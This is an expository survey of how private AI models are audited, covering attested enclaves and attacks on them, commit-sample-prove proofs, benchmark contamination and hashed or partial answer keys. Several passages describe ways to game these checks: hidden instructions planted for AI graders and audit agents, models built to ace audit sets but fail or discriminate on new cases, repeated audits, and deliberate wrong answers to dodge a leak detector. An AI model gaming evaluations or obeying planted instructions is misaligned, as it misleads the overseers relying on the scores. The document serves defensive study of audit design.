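The enclave's effect on accuracy is too small to detect in these tests. The first three rows use the same compressed model, and with 500 questions each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. Compression may also reduce accuracy less than the table suggests. Schnabl and colleagues mention a second score for the uncompressed model, 54.6%, in which unreadable answers seem to be counted as wrong, as they are in the 51.4% score. If so, the real gap is about 3 points.

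With a pass mark of 50%, the compressed model would have passed twice and failed once, so a provider could gain by trying again. This design makes that difficult because every new enclave has new keys, so the auditor has to upload the test set again for each run and can count the runs. Later readers won't know the count unless the auditor publishes it.

### Grant evaluation against a public manifest

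A public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals has a similar problem. If applicants knew the rubric, they could tailor their proposals to the model, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the model and rubric it declared. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes using an enclave to address this, but includes no prototype or measurements.

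The agency first signs a reference manifest, a list of the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and runtime (the software that runs the model). It puts the manifest in a public log when it adopts the policy, so it can't redefine the correct configuration after a complaint. When the enclave starts, the chip measures all four items and signs the measurement together with a nonce and a timestamp. A verifier then compares the measurement with the manifest.

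For each proposal, the enclave signs a bundle that contains the model's output, the report from the enclave's startup, the time from an outside timestamping service, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the model's full input and its output. The nonce covers only the startup, after which the enclave may score many proposals, so the date of a particular evaluation depends on the timestamping service.

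The cleaned text is the weak point. Applicants might hide instructions such as "assign maximum score" in white letters, so the agency's software strips out hidden content. That software runs outside the enclave, which receives the cleaned text and a hash of the original that it does not verify. An employee could delete a page during the cleaning, and the bundle would still show the correct hash of the applicant's file. Bicakci's claim that the correct model "processed the unmodified input" is therefore too strong. An auditor with the original file and the cleaning rules could repeat the cleaning and compare hashes, but running the cleaning software inside the enclave would be simpler.

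The agency also writes the manifest it will be judged by. Bicakci recognises this conflict of interest and would prefer an independent body to keep the manifest. The design doesn't record the model's purpose, which is to advise a human panel rather than make the decision. The independent body could add that too.

### A signed transcript of questions and answers

Some audits have no answer key, such as when a buyer wants to know whether a company's private code matches its documentation. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses an AI agent in an enclave to read the files, and the agent may answer only true, false, unsure or error.

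The owner of the files hashes each one, then hashes the list of hashes to get a corpus hash. It also signs a ticket with a nonce, the time and a limit on the number of questions. These two values start a chain:

H₀ = H(corpus hash, ticket)

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the agent's request, such as opening a file, and aᵢ is what the owner's system returns. Both sides sign the chain as it grows, so nobody can later remove or change an exchange. If a file doesn't match its hash on the list, the agent stops the audit. At the end, the owner signs the verdict together with the last value of the chain, and the agent signs the owner's signature together with the buyer's question.

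The corpus hash shows that the files stayed the same throughout the audit, but not that the company uses them, so the owner could submit a tidied-up copy. The nonce also comes from the owner. A buyer who asks questions live knows that the session is new, but a later reader has to trust the owner's clock.

In Rowstron's tests, the agent used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ran on Google's servers outside any enclave, so the signatures don't prove which model did the reasoning. Because the test computer lacked the necessary chip features, Rowstron emulated the enclave and its reports, so the tests provide evidence about the agent's answers but not about the hardware.

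Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. The first two questions for the agent were whether the code implemented the paper and whether the results came from that code. When given the right paper, the agent answered with a plain yes 37 times out of 42, and its other five answers looked correct on inspection. When given a randomly chosen wrong paper, it answered no all 42 times.

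Three further questions concerned only the code: whether it was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers shouldn't depend on the paper, yet 18 of 63 (29%) changed when the paper did. (Rowstron puts the share below 20%, apparently by counting all 105 answers.) An owner who dislikes a verdict on such a question could ask for another audit and might well get a better verdict, and both transcripts would be properly signed.

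An owner can also plant instructions for the agent in its files. Rowstron accepts that the system can't prevent this and relies on deterrence, because the planted text becomes part of a record the owner has signed. But only the owner can decrypt the detailed log, so a suspicious buyer might need a court to obtain it.

| Part of the claim | Attestable Audits | Grant evaluation | Agentic Witnessing |
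|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights | Measurement, checked against the manifest | Agent's code measured; language model unbound in the tests |
| Test set or input | Hash shared with the scoring code | Hash of the cleaned text; its link to the original is unproved | Corpus hash of files the owner chose |
| Scoring rule | Hash shared with the test set | Rubric and prompt template, in the measurement | The question, under the agent's signature |
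| Predictions | Not published | Output, in the signed bundle | Requests and replies, in the chain |
| Purpose | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Time | Absent | Nonce at the start, outside timestamp | Owner's nonce and clock |
| Score | In the report as described, missing from the pseudocode | In the signed output | Verdict, signed by both sides |

### What the reader has to trust

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites several projects that use attested hardware to certify a model's performance, fairness or safety, and describes this approach as an efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. Bicakci considers such proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve has since proved answers from a much larger model, which weakens that argument, but enclaves remain far faster.

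The reader has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which decides which keys count as genuine. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the manufacturer is Amazon, which also runs the machines. Somebody also has to read the measured program, because a bug in it can produce a false report with a valid signature. Schnabl and colleagues would publish the build scripts so that anyone can rebuild the program and check its measurement.

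The audit's reliability also depends on keeping the signing key secret, because anyone who extracts it from a chip can sign a report for a program that never ran. One precaution is to repeat the audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which report to believe. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single compromised chip could then leak the model and the test set.

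### Attacks on the hardware and the vendors' replies

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a server's memory and its slot. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the attack works because the chips encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time, so an observer can gradually work out secrets. On Intel's chips, these secrets include the key that signs reports.

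The vendors don't regard this as a failure of their products. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD gives the same reason for announcing no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD has made at least one exception, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, where it offers extra protection against another physical attack that it considers out of scope. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access.

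Schneier's objection is especially strong for audits, because the provider may own the machine. An insurer that keeps the server in its own building has the access and a motive to steal the key, and could then sign a score of 922 without running the test.

A newer device drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used it in *DDRop* to forge attestation reports on Intel's chips. This is another case of the replay problem, because the memory encryption keeps data secret but doesn't show that it is fresh.

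Other attacks need no physical access. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, showed that someone who controls a server's software could forge reports from AMD's chips. AMD treated this one as a flaw to repair, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware updates and the lowest version number that a verifier should accept in a report. A verifier who checks only the signature would still accept reports from vulnerable machines. Old certificates also need to be rechecked, because the flaw existed before it was announced.

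The update didn't end the problem. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on the same part of AMD's design that also forges reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered it in November, along with another attack that exposes data. An enclave report is still much better evidence than a company's word, but it is weak evidence when the provider runs the machine itself and has a lot to gain from passing.

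### The right machine and the right connection

Physical attacks are much harder in a guarded data centre, so a verifier needs to know where the chip is. An ordinary report shows which program ran but not where. The insurer could run the audit in its own office and present the report as coming from a large cloud company's data centre.

Sakurai's remedy is for the cloud company to sign a certificate for each of its chips' unique identifiers. The verifier checks that the identifier in the report is also in a certificate, which adds about 5 milliseconds. If the company sells a machine or discovers a break-in, it can cancel the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD offers cloud companies special signing keys. These approaches all depend on the company guarding its machines well, and they don't protect against software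 attacks by its own administrators.

Customers also need to know that the enclave they check is the one that reads their data. Suppose the insurer runs the audited model in one enclave and forwards every request for a report there, while an ordinary server with a cheaper model handles the claims. Each report is genuine and contains the customer's own nonce, but it describes a machine that never receives the claim. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of this problem in which an attacker reads each request and passes it on to the real service, so the customer gets the expected answer and notices nothing.

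This weakness exists in deployed products. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying reports to encrypted connections, and none prevented such relays. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

Gu and colleagues tie the report to the temporary key that the server creates for each connection. A relay that opens its own connection to the customer has a different key, so an honest enclave's report doesn't match it. Their software holds back the customer's data until the check succeeds. *PRA-TLS* (2026) ties the report to a machine instead. An enclave on the intended machine encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key that only that machine can derive. If an attacker forwards the request to another machine,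 the keys differ and the check fails.

Schnabl and colleagues' design already handles much of this. Customers encrypt their prompts with a key from the enclave's own report, and the signed answer names the prompt and the model, so an ordinary server can neither read the claim nor sign a reply. The insurer also can't send a customer last year's answer, because the enclave encrypts each reply with a new key that came with the request. But the signed reports in the printed protocol contain no nonce or date, so if the customer later shows one to a regulator, the regulator can't tell from it when the enclave gave the answer.

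## When a correctly bound result does not predict behaviour in use

Suppose the proof in the insurer's audit covers the committed weights, the auditor's 1,024 cases, the agreed scoring rule and the right purpose, and the insurer later proves that the same weights decide its customers' claims. The regulator still has evidence about only those 1,024 past cases, and each customer's claim is a new case. If the insurer knew the test cases before it finished its model, the regulator may learn very little from the score about how the model treats anyone else.

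Luck and colleagues produced models that scored over 99% on the audit set but under 30% on new cases from the same distribution. A proof of the 99% score would still be valid. In fairness tests, the models gave men and women favourable decisions at almost equal rates on the audit set, but treated them almost as differently as possible on other data. Another model, much like one a dishonest insurer might want, was almost always right on the audit set and denied about as many cases there as an honest model, but it denied nearly every new case.

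Requiring the company to prove that it trained the model correctly would not have exposed these models, and standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not expose them either. The company may need only a small fraction of the test set in advance.

Most of these experiments used decision trees, simple models that apply a series of threshold tests. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and the gap is smaller. On employment data, one type of network averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on other cases. That gap is still large enough to make a poor model look close to the insurer's pass mark of 90%.

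### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published schemes for auditing private models and found six at least partly vulnerable. The vulnerabilities come from who chooses the data and when the provider sees it. They stress that the cryptography is not broken.

In three of the six, the provider chooses the data. P2NIA, a fairness audit, lets the provider supply the test set. Confidential-PROFITT checks fairness on the provider's training data and assumes the provider reports that data honestly. Confidential-DPproof proves that the provider followed a training procedure meant to protect people's privacy, but the provider can choose training data that defeats the protection.

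The other three are proofs of accuracy, including zkCNN for image classifiers and ezDPS for several older kinds of model. Their papers don't specify when the provider sees the test set, but they mention public datasets, which a provider can study beforehand. These schemes are vulnerable only when used with a test set the provider has had a chance to study, so the count of six partly reflects missing instructions about when to reveal it.

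Kang and colleagues' escrow procedure avoids the problem because the provider publishes its weight hash before receiving the test set. FairProof avoids it by issuing a separate fairness certificate for each customer's case. OATH can check customers' real queries, although the provider may be able to choose the data for its first stage. None of the three offers a formal guarantee about cases it hasn't covered.

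### The property checked and the property wanted

A proof of accuracy concerns the error rate on a particular sample S of n cases:

error_S = wrong answers in S ÷ n

This is an empirical property, which anyone with the model and the sample can count. The regulator wants to know a distributional property:

error_D = the probability that the model is wrong on a new case drawn from D

Here D is the distribution that customers' cases come from. Nobody can count this error rate, because most of the cases don't exist yet. An auditor can only estimate it from a sample, and a good model may be unlucky on that sample or a bad one lucky. Luck and colleagues therefore use three conditions, separated by a margin δ:

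- **Wanted:** error_D is at most t.
- **Checked:** error_S is at most t + δ.
- **Guaranteed after a pass:** error_D is at most t + 2δ, except with a small probability of error.

The insurer's audit allows errors on up to 10% of its 1,024 cases. With a margin of 4.2 percentage points, a model whose true accuracy is at least 94.2% has at least a 95% chance of passing, and one below 85.8% has at least a 95% chance of failing. A model between those two accuracies could pass or fail. These figures hold only if the insurer chose its model without knowing the cases.

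### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues repair the audit by fixing the order of three steps:

1. The provider commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n fresh cases independently from D and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the model behind this commitment meets the checked condition on these cases.

The proof in step 3 has to cover both the commitment and the cases, so that the provider can't substitute a model built after seeing the cases.

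Their theorem applies to any property for which the auditor can bound two probabilities, whichever model the provider has chosen:

Pr[the sample check fails, given that the model has the wanted property] ≤ p(false fail)

Pr[the sample check passes, given that the model lacks the guaranteed property] ≤ p(false pass)

An honest provider with a good model then fails the whole audit with a probability of at most p(false fail). A dishonest provider with a bad model passes with a probability of at most p(false pass), plus the tiny chance of breaking the proof system or the commitment. For accuracy, both bounds equal

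2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 independently drawn test cases, the probability that measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by more than 2 points is at most 0.07%. An auditor who wants to guarantee 90% accuracy with that confidence should set the pass mark at 92%.

The second half of the theorem is harder to prove because the model stays hidden. The proof uses an extractor that recovers a model from a successful prover, then reruns the prover with a newly drawn test set and recovers a model again. If the two models are the same, that model has passed a test drawn after it was fixed, which a bad model rarely does. If they differ, the provider has opened one commitment in two ways, which the binding property rules out.

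The guarantee fails if the provider commits to a model after the auditor draws the cases. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent random results is likely to stray from its expected value, and it applies only if the model is fixed before the draw. A provider that sees the cases first can pick a model that is right on them and wrong elsewhere, and that model is certain to pass. The zero-knowledge proof would be the same in either order, so a later reader needs separate evidence that the commitment came first.

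The false-pass probability is the chance that a bad model passes, which can be very different from the chance that a passing model is bad. Suppose 100 bad models and 5 good ones enter an audit with a false-pass probability of 5%. About five bad models could pass along with the five good ones, so half of the certificates would go to bad models. The 0.07% false-pass probability is much safer if many weak models apply.

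Existing accuracy proofs, including the one in zkCNN, can serve as step 3 without changes. The template doesn't help Confidential-DPproof, whose privacy guarantee concerns the provider's own training data, because the auditor can't replace that data with a fresh sample.

### How many cases the auditor needs

Rearranging Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of cases needed to estimate accuracy to within δ, with a probability α of missing by more:

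n ≥ ln(2/α) ÷ 2δ²

For a margin of 2 points at 95% confidence, δ is 0.02 and α is 0.05. The formula gives 3.689 ÷ 0.0008, or 4,612 cases.

An auditor may want to check several rules on the same cases, such as overall accuracy, wrongful denials and accuracy for older customers' claims. With 20 rules, each estimate has its own chance of being off, so the auditor keeps the total risk at 5% by allowing each rule a twentieth of it. The numerator becomes ln(800), or 6.685, and the auditor needs 8,356 cases, less than twice as many as for one rule.

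| Margin at 95% confidence | One rule | 20 rules at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 1,337 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 8,356 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 33,424 |

These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true accuracy. If the accuracy is near 90%, the usual normal approximation gives about 865 cases for a margin of 2 points. An auditor on a tight budget might reasonably use that figure, but it lacks the same guarantee.

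The cases must also be independent and come from the right distribution, D. If 4,612 insurance claims come from only ten hospitals, they contain less information than the formula assumes, because claims from the same hospital tend to resemble each other. If the insurer starts selling policies in another country, D changes, so the old result no longer carries the same guarantee.

### Leaving most of the evaluation to the provider

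Judging a model's answer can take more work than collecting the case, for example if a doctor has to read every answer. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how an auditor can leave most of this work to the provider without having to trust it. In an interactive proof of proximity, a verifier questions an untrusted prover and inspects a small part of a large object to check that the whole is close to what the prover claims.

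In the simplest version, the auditor sends all the cases, and the provider marks the model's answer to each one as right or wrong. The auditor checks that the marks roughly agree with the claimed score, then picks some cases at random and evaluates those itself.

The number of cases needed depends on the gap g between the errors in a claim that the auditor must tolerate and those it must catch. With a gap of 8 points, the formula gives the same 4,612 cases as before. Suppose the provider overstates its accuracy by more than 8 points. The check on the average allows the marks to differ from the claim by 4 points, and sampling error may account for another 2. The remaining 2 points must come from false marks, so at least 2% of the marks are wrong. If the auditor checks 149 random cases, it has about a 95% chance of finding a false mark.

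The auditor evaluates 149 cases instead of 4,612, but the result is less precise. If the auditor accepts a claim of 90% accuracy, the strongest guarantee is a true accuracy of 82%. Narrowing that gap to 2 points would take 73,778 cases, of which the auditor would check 598. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole score avoids this loss of precision because it covers every case, so only the sampling error remains.

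Couteau and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed and that the auditor can query it. They consider one of the most important next steps to be connecting their method to cryptographic proofs. To combine the two, the provider could commit to its weights, send all the marks and then supply a proof of inference for each of the 149 cases the auditor picks. At 17 cents per image, based on Kang and colleagues' estimates, these proofs would cost about $25, compared with roughly $770 for all 4,612 cases.

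The method also allows for honest disagreement about what counts as a good answer. If the provider's and the auditor's graders may disagree on 2% of cases, the method subtracts twice that amount from the gap. A gap of 8 points then shrinks to 4, and the provider has to evaluate about four times as many cases. If the graders could disagree on 4% or more, the method would not work with an 8-point gap.

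The auditor has to collect the real cases however much the provider helps. Couteau and colleagues prove that the number required grows in proportion to 1/g², regardless of how many questions the auditor asks. Claims close to 0% or 100% are an exception. If a provider claims that its model never gives a harmful answer, about 150 harmless answers in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 2%.

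### Test cases that nobody can know in advance

The order of commitment and disclosure protects a regulator only if the auditor keeps the cases secret. A dishonest auditor could send them to the insurer a month early, and the final certificate would look the same.

Artificial test cases can remove this dependence on the auditor. Couteau and colleagues consider a public generator, a program that turns random numbers into test cases. The parties first fix the generator, the model, the scoring rules and the method for deriving the random numbers. A future public value, such as a particular lottery result, then determines the whole test set, which anyone can rebuild later. If a reliable date shows that the model commitment came before the draw, the provider can't have known the cases when it committed to the model. A lottery suits this purpose because anyone able to rig it would have a more profitable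 reason to do so than influencing the test set.

Randomness beacons, services that publish random values on a schedule, are more convenient. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes using the one run by NIST, which releases 512 random bits every minute. Combining several sources with XOR also gives a random result, provided at least one source is random and nobody can choose a source's value after seeing the others.

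A public set also lets many auditors share the provider's work. For 20 rules with a gap of 8 points, the provider runs its model once on 8,356 generated cases, and each auditor then chooses its own random checks. The auditors must keep those choices secret until the provider has sent its marks, so they can't derive the choices from the same public value. Their results are also not fully independent, because if the shared sample happens to make the model look better than it is, every auditor will be misled in the same way.

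The weakness of this approach is that the certificate describes generated cases, which may differ from real ones. If the two differ by 1 percentage point in total variation distance, the probability of any event differs by at most 1 point, and so does overall accuracy. But for a group making up 10% of the generated cases, Couteau and colleagues' bound allows accuracy to differ by up to 22 points. Their method doesn't measure how realistic the generator is, and doing so may require a lot of real data.

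A beacon can also select real cases from a pool. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff built a system that does this, NoCherry, and describe it in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026). The owner of a dataset makes a salted hash of every item and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. Each server refuses any list that arrives too late and signs a timestamped receipt for the others. The beacon publishes a value every three seconds, and the value two rounds after the one current at signing determines which items the owner must reveal. The selection is fair if the beacon is secure and at least one of the required servers is honest.

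For the insurer's audit, the auditor could register a pool of 100,000 past claims and include the insurer's model commitment in the same signed record. The beacon would then pick the 4,612 test cases, so neither side could favour easy or hard ones. The pool must still be kept secret from the insurer, which could otherwise choose a model that does well on all 100,000 claims. A random draw from the pool wouldn't reveal this.

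The owner could also register many versions of its list and show only the one with the most favourable draw. Karamuk and colleagues consider a dataset of 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, from which the beacon selects 100. A single draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time. If the owner can choose from five hidden draws, the chance that at least one misses them all is 88%. They propose agreeing on a name for the audit in advance and having each server accept only one list under that name. The verifier must also ask the servers directly which list they hold, because the owner could otherwise abandon an unfavourable draw, blame a server failure and start again under a new name.

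### When a test set can be used again

An ordinary commit-sample-prove audit can use its test set only once, because the provider sees the cases. The insurer can't retake the same test after fixing its mistakes, since its new model would depend on the old cases.

Several models can be tested on the same set if every provider commits to its model before the auditor releases the set. The calculation is the same as for several rules, so 8,356 cases are enough to estimate the accuracy of 20 committed models to within 2 percentage points. The auditor can also apply new rules to a committed model later if nobody chose those rules after looking at the results.

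Auditors can reuse a test set more if they keep its cases permanently hidden, for example by running each audit inside an enclave, but the results still reveal something about the cases. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that even with a hidden test set, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly once the choice of model depends on earlier results. A provider that learns its exact score each time can make small changes and keep the ones that happen to help on those cases.

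*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method that releases only pass or fail and divides the allowed risk among all possible sequences of decisions. For example, suppose the insurer may try 20 times and stops when it passes. Before each attempt, it knows only that all the earlier ones failed, so it could have listed its 20 models in advance, and 8,356 cases are enough to test them all. If it kept submitting models after a pass, 20 decisions could lead to about a million different models. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of that number, so 21,940 cases would be enough.

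In practice, reusing a test set often does less damage than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites an analysis of over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. The analysis compared the rankings competitors could see during each contest with the final rankings on separate data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But those competitors knew that unseen data would decide the winner, so they had little reason to target the visible cases. A provider that wants to pass an audit and then behave differently has a strong reason to target them, so the auditor should plan for the worst case.

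### The cost of fresh data

Fresh cases can take a lot of work because somebody has to establish the right answer to each. If a claims expert needs 15 minutes per case, 4,612 cases take 1,153 hours, or about 29 working weeks. The insurer may need a new set for every version of its model. An auditor could reduce this work by testing only major versions, but the certificate wouldn't cover the updates in between.

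Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to collecting fresh data. One is to keep the test set hidden during the audit with secure multi-party computation, which Arc also uses. The other is to use an enclave, which needs less computation and keeps the test set similarly secret, unless the insurer owns the machine and breaks into it.

The other option is to audit the model continuously on customers' own cases, as FairProof and OATH do. These cases come from the right distribution by definition, and nobody has to collect them separately. To measure accuracy, somebody still has to work out the correct decisions. The results also arrive only after the model has started affecting people, so a regulator could use them to withdraw approval but not to decide whether to grant it.

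### What the dataset hash still contributes

A hash of the test set, together with a trustworthy date, records which cases the auditor drew and when, but it can't show that the cases were fresh or typical. If the insurer's model does badly in use, an investigator can ask the auditor for the original cases and use the hash to check that the auditor hasn't substituted a better set. The investigator might then find that the labels were wrong, or that the cases came from the insurer's own files and were never secret.

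The dates also help a reader judge the audit. If the model commitment has a receipt from 3 March and a lottery on 10 March determined the cases, the model was committed before the cases were chosen. If the auditor instead registered the test set on 1 March, the audit can still be sound, but only if the auditor kept the cases secret until the commitment on 3 March.

An auditor who publishes a separate hash of each case should salt every one, as NoCherry does, so that the insurer can't match the hashes against its old claims. Karamuk and colleagues found that committing to 100,000 items this way took only 0.2 seconds and that each item adds 67 bytes.

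They also point out that their protocol can't show whether the owner left anything out before making the list. An auditor who excluded every complicated claim from the pool would get a valid receipt and a fair random draw, and the insurer's score would describe only simple claims. To rule this out, someone has to compare the pool with an outside record, such as the regulator's own count of claims by type.

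## Hidden test sets, published hashes and reported scores

The insurer's auditor wrote its own test and used it on one company. Most published AI scores come from benchmarks, which are test sets that many developers share, often for years. A benchmark's maintainer has to decide whether to publish it, and either choice gives readers a reason to doubt the scores.

Anyone can inspect a public benchmark and repeat the test. But developers train large models on much of the internet, so the questions and answers may end up in the training data, which is known as contamination. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, give the example of GPT-4, which solved 10 of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and 0 of 10 recent ones.

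Questions also leak when researchers send them to a company's servers, which can store them all. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 42% of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked items from 263 benchmarks.

A private benchmark avoids much of this, but readers have to trust whoever runs it, and that organization may have awkward ties to the companies it tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and has exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, also supplies training data to developers.

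They recommend keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring thresholds private, and publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. That protects the questions, but if only the benchmark's keeper knows the scoring rule, the keeper could change it after seeing the results.

### What a published hash adds

Published hashes can also stop a benchmark's keeper from changing its test, as they do for the insurer. If the keeper publishes salted hashes of the questions, answers and scoring code before testing any model, it can't secretly swap in easier questions or change the scoring rule later to help a favoured company.

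Someone must still check that the tests use the committed files. Rajore and colleagues warn that a keeper could show an auditor a good dataset and then test models on a poor one. To prevent this, the keeper can give a zero-knowledge proof that the test used the committed dataset, or an enclave can check the dataset against the commitment before running the test. If the commitment is a Merkle root, the keeper could also release a few questions each year and show that they belonged to the original set without revealing the rest.

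A valid hash doesn't show that the questions are good. A hash of the first version of FrontierMath would have been valid, but Epoch AI found errors in 42% of its 350 problems. It released a second version in June 2026 and, according to systems-analysis.ru, corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

Rajore and colleagues suggest a spot check for quality. The keeper commits to each item separately, the auditor picks 100 at random, and the keeper opens those. If fewer than 95% of the items are good, the chance that all 100 sampled items are good is below 0.6%. For FrontierMath, a random sample of just ten problems would have had about a 99.6% chance of including a faulty one. But the auditor would also have had to recognise the fault, and these problems can take expert mathematicians hours or days.

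A hash can't show that the test is secret either, because it stays the same however many companies have a copy. Epoch AI could publish one root for the problems OpenAI can see and another for the rest, and report the scores separately. Readers would still have to trust Epoch AI about who has seen which problems.

A hash of the test set also cannot show that a model never saw the questions in training. Evidence of that has to come from the training itself. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that adds a record of every training step to a signed chain of hashes. Each record covers the data used and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. The software replays randomly chosen steps to catch false records, and a verifier can later ask whether a particular text was in the training data. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the software made training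 take at most 1.19 times as long and increased memory use by at most 11%.

The fast version relies on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate a scrambled program, which is a strong assumption when the trainer controls the computer. The queries also match only exact text, so they would probably miss a translation or a paraphrase. That matters because some multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones, and Rajore and colleagues note that a model may recover the answers from the English version.

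### Public questions with hidden answers

A keeper can publish the questions and withhold only the answers. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed this for dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, where a published answer key would be a handbook. The method works as follows:

1. Several experts write questions and hash their answers, using each question as the salt.
2. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, and the experts hash their own answers in the same way.
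3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or where the hashes disagree, and publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers.

The auditor can therefore check that the experts agree without learning what they said. A developer tests its model by hashing the model's answers and looking for matches.

The answers have to be exact, because "ethanol" and "Ethanol" have different hashes. They also have to be hard to guess, since the salt is public. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. At that speed, trying 10,000 chemical names would take one core a week, but 1,000 rented cores would need ten minutes. If a mediocre model can produce the right answer in its first 100 attempts, one core can find it in under two hours.

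Hashmarks fixes the answer key but not the model or its predictions, so a developer can falsely claim a perfect score or hide a worrying one. Bricman acknowledges this and says the method is useful only to developers who sincerely want to know what their own models can do.

*P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) replaces the hashed answers with zero-knowledge proofs. It uses problems whose answers are easy to check. For a discrete logarithm problem, the provider proves that it knows the exponent without revealing it, as in Schnorr's protocol, and anyone can check the proof. This keeps the answers out of future training data, and nobody has to trust a keeper to mark the test. In experiments with leading models, the method separated stronger models from weaker ones.

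It can't be used for the insurer's claims, because no simple equation shows whether a claim deserves payment. A proof that an answer is correct also doesn't show who found it. A company could solve the problems with ordinary software and credit its language model, just as the vehicle in Hermes' Seal could submit boxes that its detector never produced. A rival could also copy the proof and submit it as its own, unless the proved statement names the company.

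*CapBencher*, from the same conference, deliberately publishes an incomplete answer key. Each question has several correct answers, and the keeper publishes one at random. For example, if a question asks for a prime number between 10 and 14, both 11 and 13 are right, but the key lists only one. A model that can solve every question but has had no access to the key will match it about half the time on such questions, so a score well above 50% suggests that the key has leaked.

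With 1,024 such questions, a perfect model would match about 512 and would have about a one in 1,000 chance of matching 562 or more. *CapBencher* reports accurate detection across a range of benchmarks, models and training methods. The modified test also ranks models in the same order as the original, although halving every score makes models with similar scores harder to tell apart.

The alarm works less well for a weak model. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions and has memorised the key for a third of them. It will match the key on about 47%, which is below the 50% limit, and will look as if it can solve 93%. A company that has the key can also make its model give a few wrong answers to stay under the limit. *CapBencher* is therefore better at catching accidental contamination than careful cheating.

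Epoch AI now also has a benchmark with no answer key to leak. Its *AI in math* describes FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each one, and the problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. A problem loses this protection once somebody publishes a solution.

### Hiding the whole test, or the model's name

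Rajore and colleagues' system, TRUCE, hides the questions as well as the answers. Its users can choose whom to trust: the model's owner, the dataset's owner, a third party, the maker of an enclave, or nobody, in which case the two owners use secure multi-party computation. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each question took 0.0530 seconds using a trusted third party and 0.0535 seconds using an enclave on a graphics card. With multi-party computation, each question took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long, and the two computers exchanged 199 terabytes of data for 5,153 questions.

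An evening and a day of computing may be acceptable for an important audit. But the fast multi-party systems are usually secure only if both sides run the software faithfully, and an auditor who suspects the provider of cheating can't rely on that.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) deals with grading. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the judge may be biased if it knows which model wrote them. In the paper's protocol, the judge commits to its score on a blockchain, a public record that is hard to alter, and reveals the score only after the system has disclosed which model wrote the answer.

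This fixes the score, but not the test set, the answer or the model that wrote it. It also doesn't prove that the judge was blind. An operator could privately tell the judge the model's name before the judge commits, and Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that a judge might recognise a model by its style.

Their pilot study gives only weak evidence that the bias exists. Seven models graded answers from three models to 58 questions, with and without the name. The two main categories, factual and subjective questions, gave 36 pairings of a judge with a model. Three of these reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. None would remain significant after a standard correction for 36 comparisons. The largest effect, in which one judge scored answers 7 points higher with the name shown, comes from a small group of questions about computer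 chips and geopolitics. Pardasani and Singh call for larger samples.

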